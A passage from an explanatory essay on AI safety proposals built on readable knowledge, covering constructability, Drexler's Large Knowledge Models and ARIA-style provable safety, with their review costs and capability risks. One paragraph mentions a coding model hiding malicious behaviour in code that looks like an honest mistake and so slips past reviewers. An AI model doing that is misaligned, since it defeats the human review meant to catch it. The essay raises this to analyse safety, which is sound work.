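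They hope this would let people delete dangerous skills before release. A household robot, for example, would have no function for fighting. But skills can combine in unexpected ways. A robot that can carry a knife to the dishwasher can also carry it towards a person.

Segerie and Gédéon's best evidence that plain code can become very capable is Stockfish, a chess program that used no deep learning before 2020. Over ten major versions, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With a gap that large, the newer version should score about 99% against the older one. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so a chess program is much easier to test than a program that does housework.

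Their own prototype was less impressive. It recognised one category of flower by combining small networks for parts such as petals, following an ontology written with the help of Anthropic's Claude. It scored 76% on a test where guessing would score 50% and an ordinary small network scored 92%. People also had to sort the pieces of each image by hand because the AI models they tried were too unreliable.

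A general AI might need far more code than Stockfish. Segerie and Gédéon imagine someone who learns a new concept every minute for 20 years, or about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, the size they give for Apple's macOS. If one reviewer could properly check 100 lines an hour, reading all of it once would take about 500 working years.

The reviewers would also have to understand how the parts interact. XCON had only 6,200 rules and was already hard to maintain. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is entirely explicit, but it is too long to read, so people rely on programs to check it. The programs can check it because the hypothesis is stated exactly, and nobody has stated as exactly what it would mean for a household robot to be safe.

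A commenter also pointed to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Even when noticed, the malicious code in the best entries looks like an honest mistake, so reviewers would need to find every bug to be sure they had found all of it. Strict rules about how the coding model may write code would help, such as a fixed maximum number of repetitions for every loop, which a simple program can check. Segerie and Gédéon admit that they mostly set aside the possibility of deep deception by the coding model.

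If constructability worked, it could create a new route to capable AI. Segerie and Gédéon prefer many narrow programs, but they also discuss using one generation of language model to write a better one in plain code, which they consider feasible but unsafe. They accept that it might lead to AI that improves itself, or to programs that run extremely fast or learn from very little data, though they doubt it would overtake deep learning. Anyone who stole the finished code could also use it.

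Success on that scale would disprove the claim that systems made of explicit knowledge stay narrow, since it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the code. The new AI might also fall outside laws based on the number of training operations, because it would need little or no training of its own.

### Large Knowledge Models

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wants AI to organise what humanity knows. His essay *Large Knowledge Models* (updated July 2025) proposes AI systems that would collect all public information, combine it, look for contradictions and draw further conclusions. People could then see what is known or disputed in a field, and where each conclusion came from. He describes the results as "tools for expanding human capabilities, not autonomous entities".

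Drexler's proposed knowledge stores would be less readable than Cyc because they would hold most of their knowledge as vectors, which are lists of a thousand or more numbers that represent meanings. Language models already use vectors internally, and he argues that vectors can express shades of meaning that get lost in words. Unlike the knowledge inside a language model, each vector would be a separate item with its sources attached, so people could add, correct or remove it without retraining anything.

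For Ada, this would be a partial improvement on a language model. If her allergy record was a mistake, someone could find the vectors that came from it and delete them. But they couldn't read a vector directly. They would have to use a language model to put it into words, and the wording might be wrong. The problem would be worse for a conclusion the system had drawn from hundreds of sources, because no single document would contain the same idea. Most of the knowledge would therefore not be explicit, even though its sources and the links between items would be.

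Drexler grants that better knowledge could also speed up war and job losses. He thinks it would probably still do more good than harm, because governments and companies would understand their options better and might find solutions that suit everyone, such as ways to make defence easier than attack. This is possible, but a government could also use the same knowledge to work out how to win a war quickly, and Drexler gives no strong reason to expect the peaceful uses to come first.

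Calling the system a tool doesn't remove this risk. Drexler expects it to help people plan, build and deploy complex technology. He also expects that a language model connected to it would work like an AI with a huge long-term memory. A short program could then turn the model and the system into an agent, as it could with the question-answering systems discussed earlier.

### How much the model has to know

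These proposals, like Scientist AI and Ruthenis's readable world model, face a dilemma. A model that contains too little knowledge can't help people understand or control an advanced AI, but one that contains enough might make AI more capable.

Many safety proofs would need a model of human behaviour, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could make one both readable and highly accurate. They add that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. Developers might therefore have to build one general AI before they could prove that another is safe around people.

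They deal with this by allowing for a range of behaviour instead of predicting it, as with Ada's kidneys. This works well when the range is narrow. But if the model allows for the nurse doing anything, including giving Ada a huge extra dose, no pump setting is provably safe. So when the model contains less information about people, the AI can do less with a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer critics who think the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so if such an AI is possible, such a model must be too. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't show that people could build a *readable* model that accurate before somebody builds the dangerous AI.

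ARIA's tools could increase capability more directly. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on the tools and examples that ARIA releases, and welcomes this because models that are better at proofs will make the tools more valuable. He also points out that a model can't easily cheat a proof checker. AlphaProof learned so much from Lean under these same conditions. The benefits for defence may well justify the increase in capability, but a model that practises proving software secure may also get better at finding where the proof fails, which an attacker could use.

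Byrnes's readable model carries less of this risk as long as it contains only ordinary human knowledge. Leading language models already contain most of that knowledge, and the labels that the readable model adds would mainly help people. But if researchers kept adding the AI's own discoveries so that they could understand its plans, the model would become a clear, well-organised record of those discoveries that other AI systems could also learn from.

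A project can also limit the risk by covering only one subject. A verified firewall needs a precise model of network traffic, but it doesn't need a model of chemistry or of how people make decisions. Drexler's knowledge models can't be limited in this way, because their purpose is to connect knowledge from different fields.
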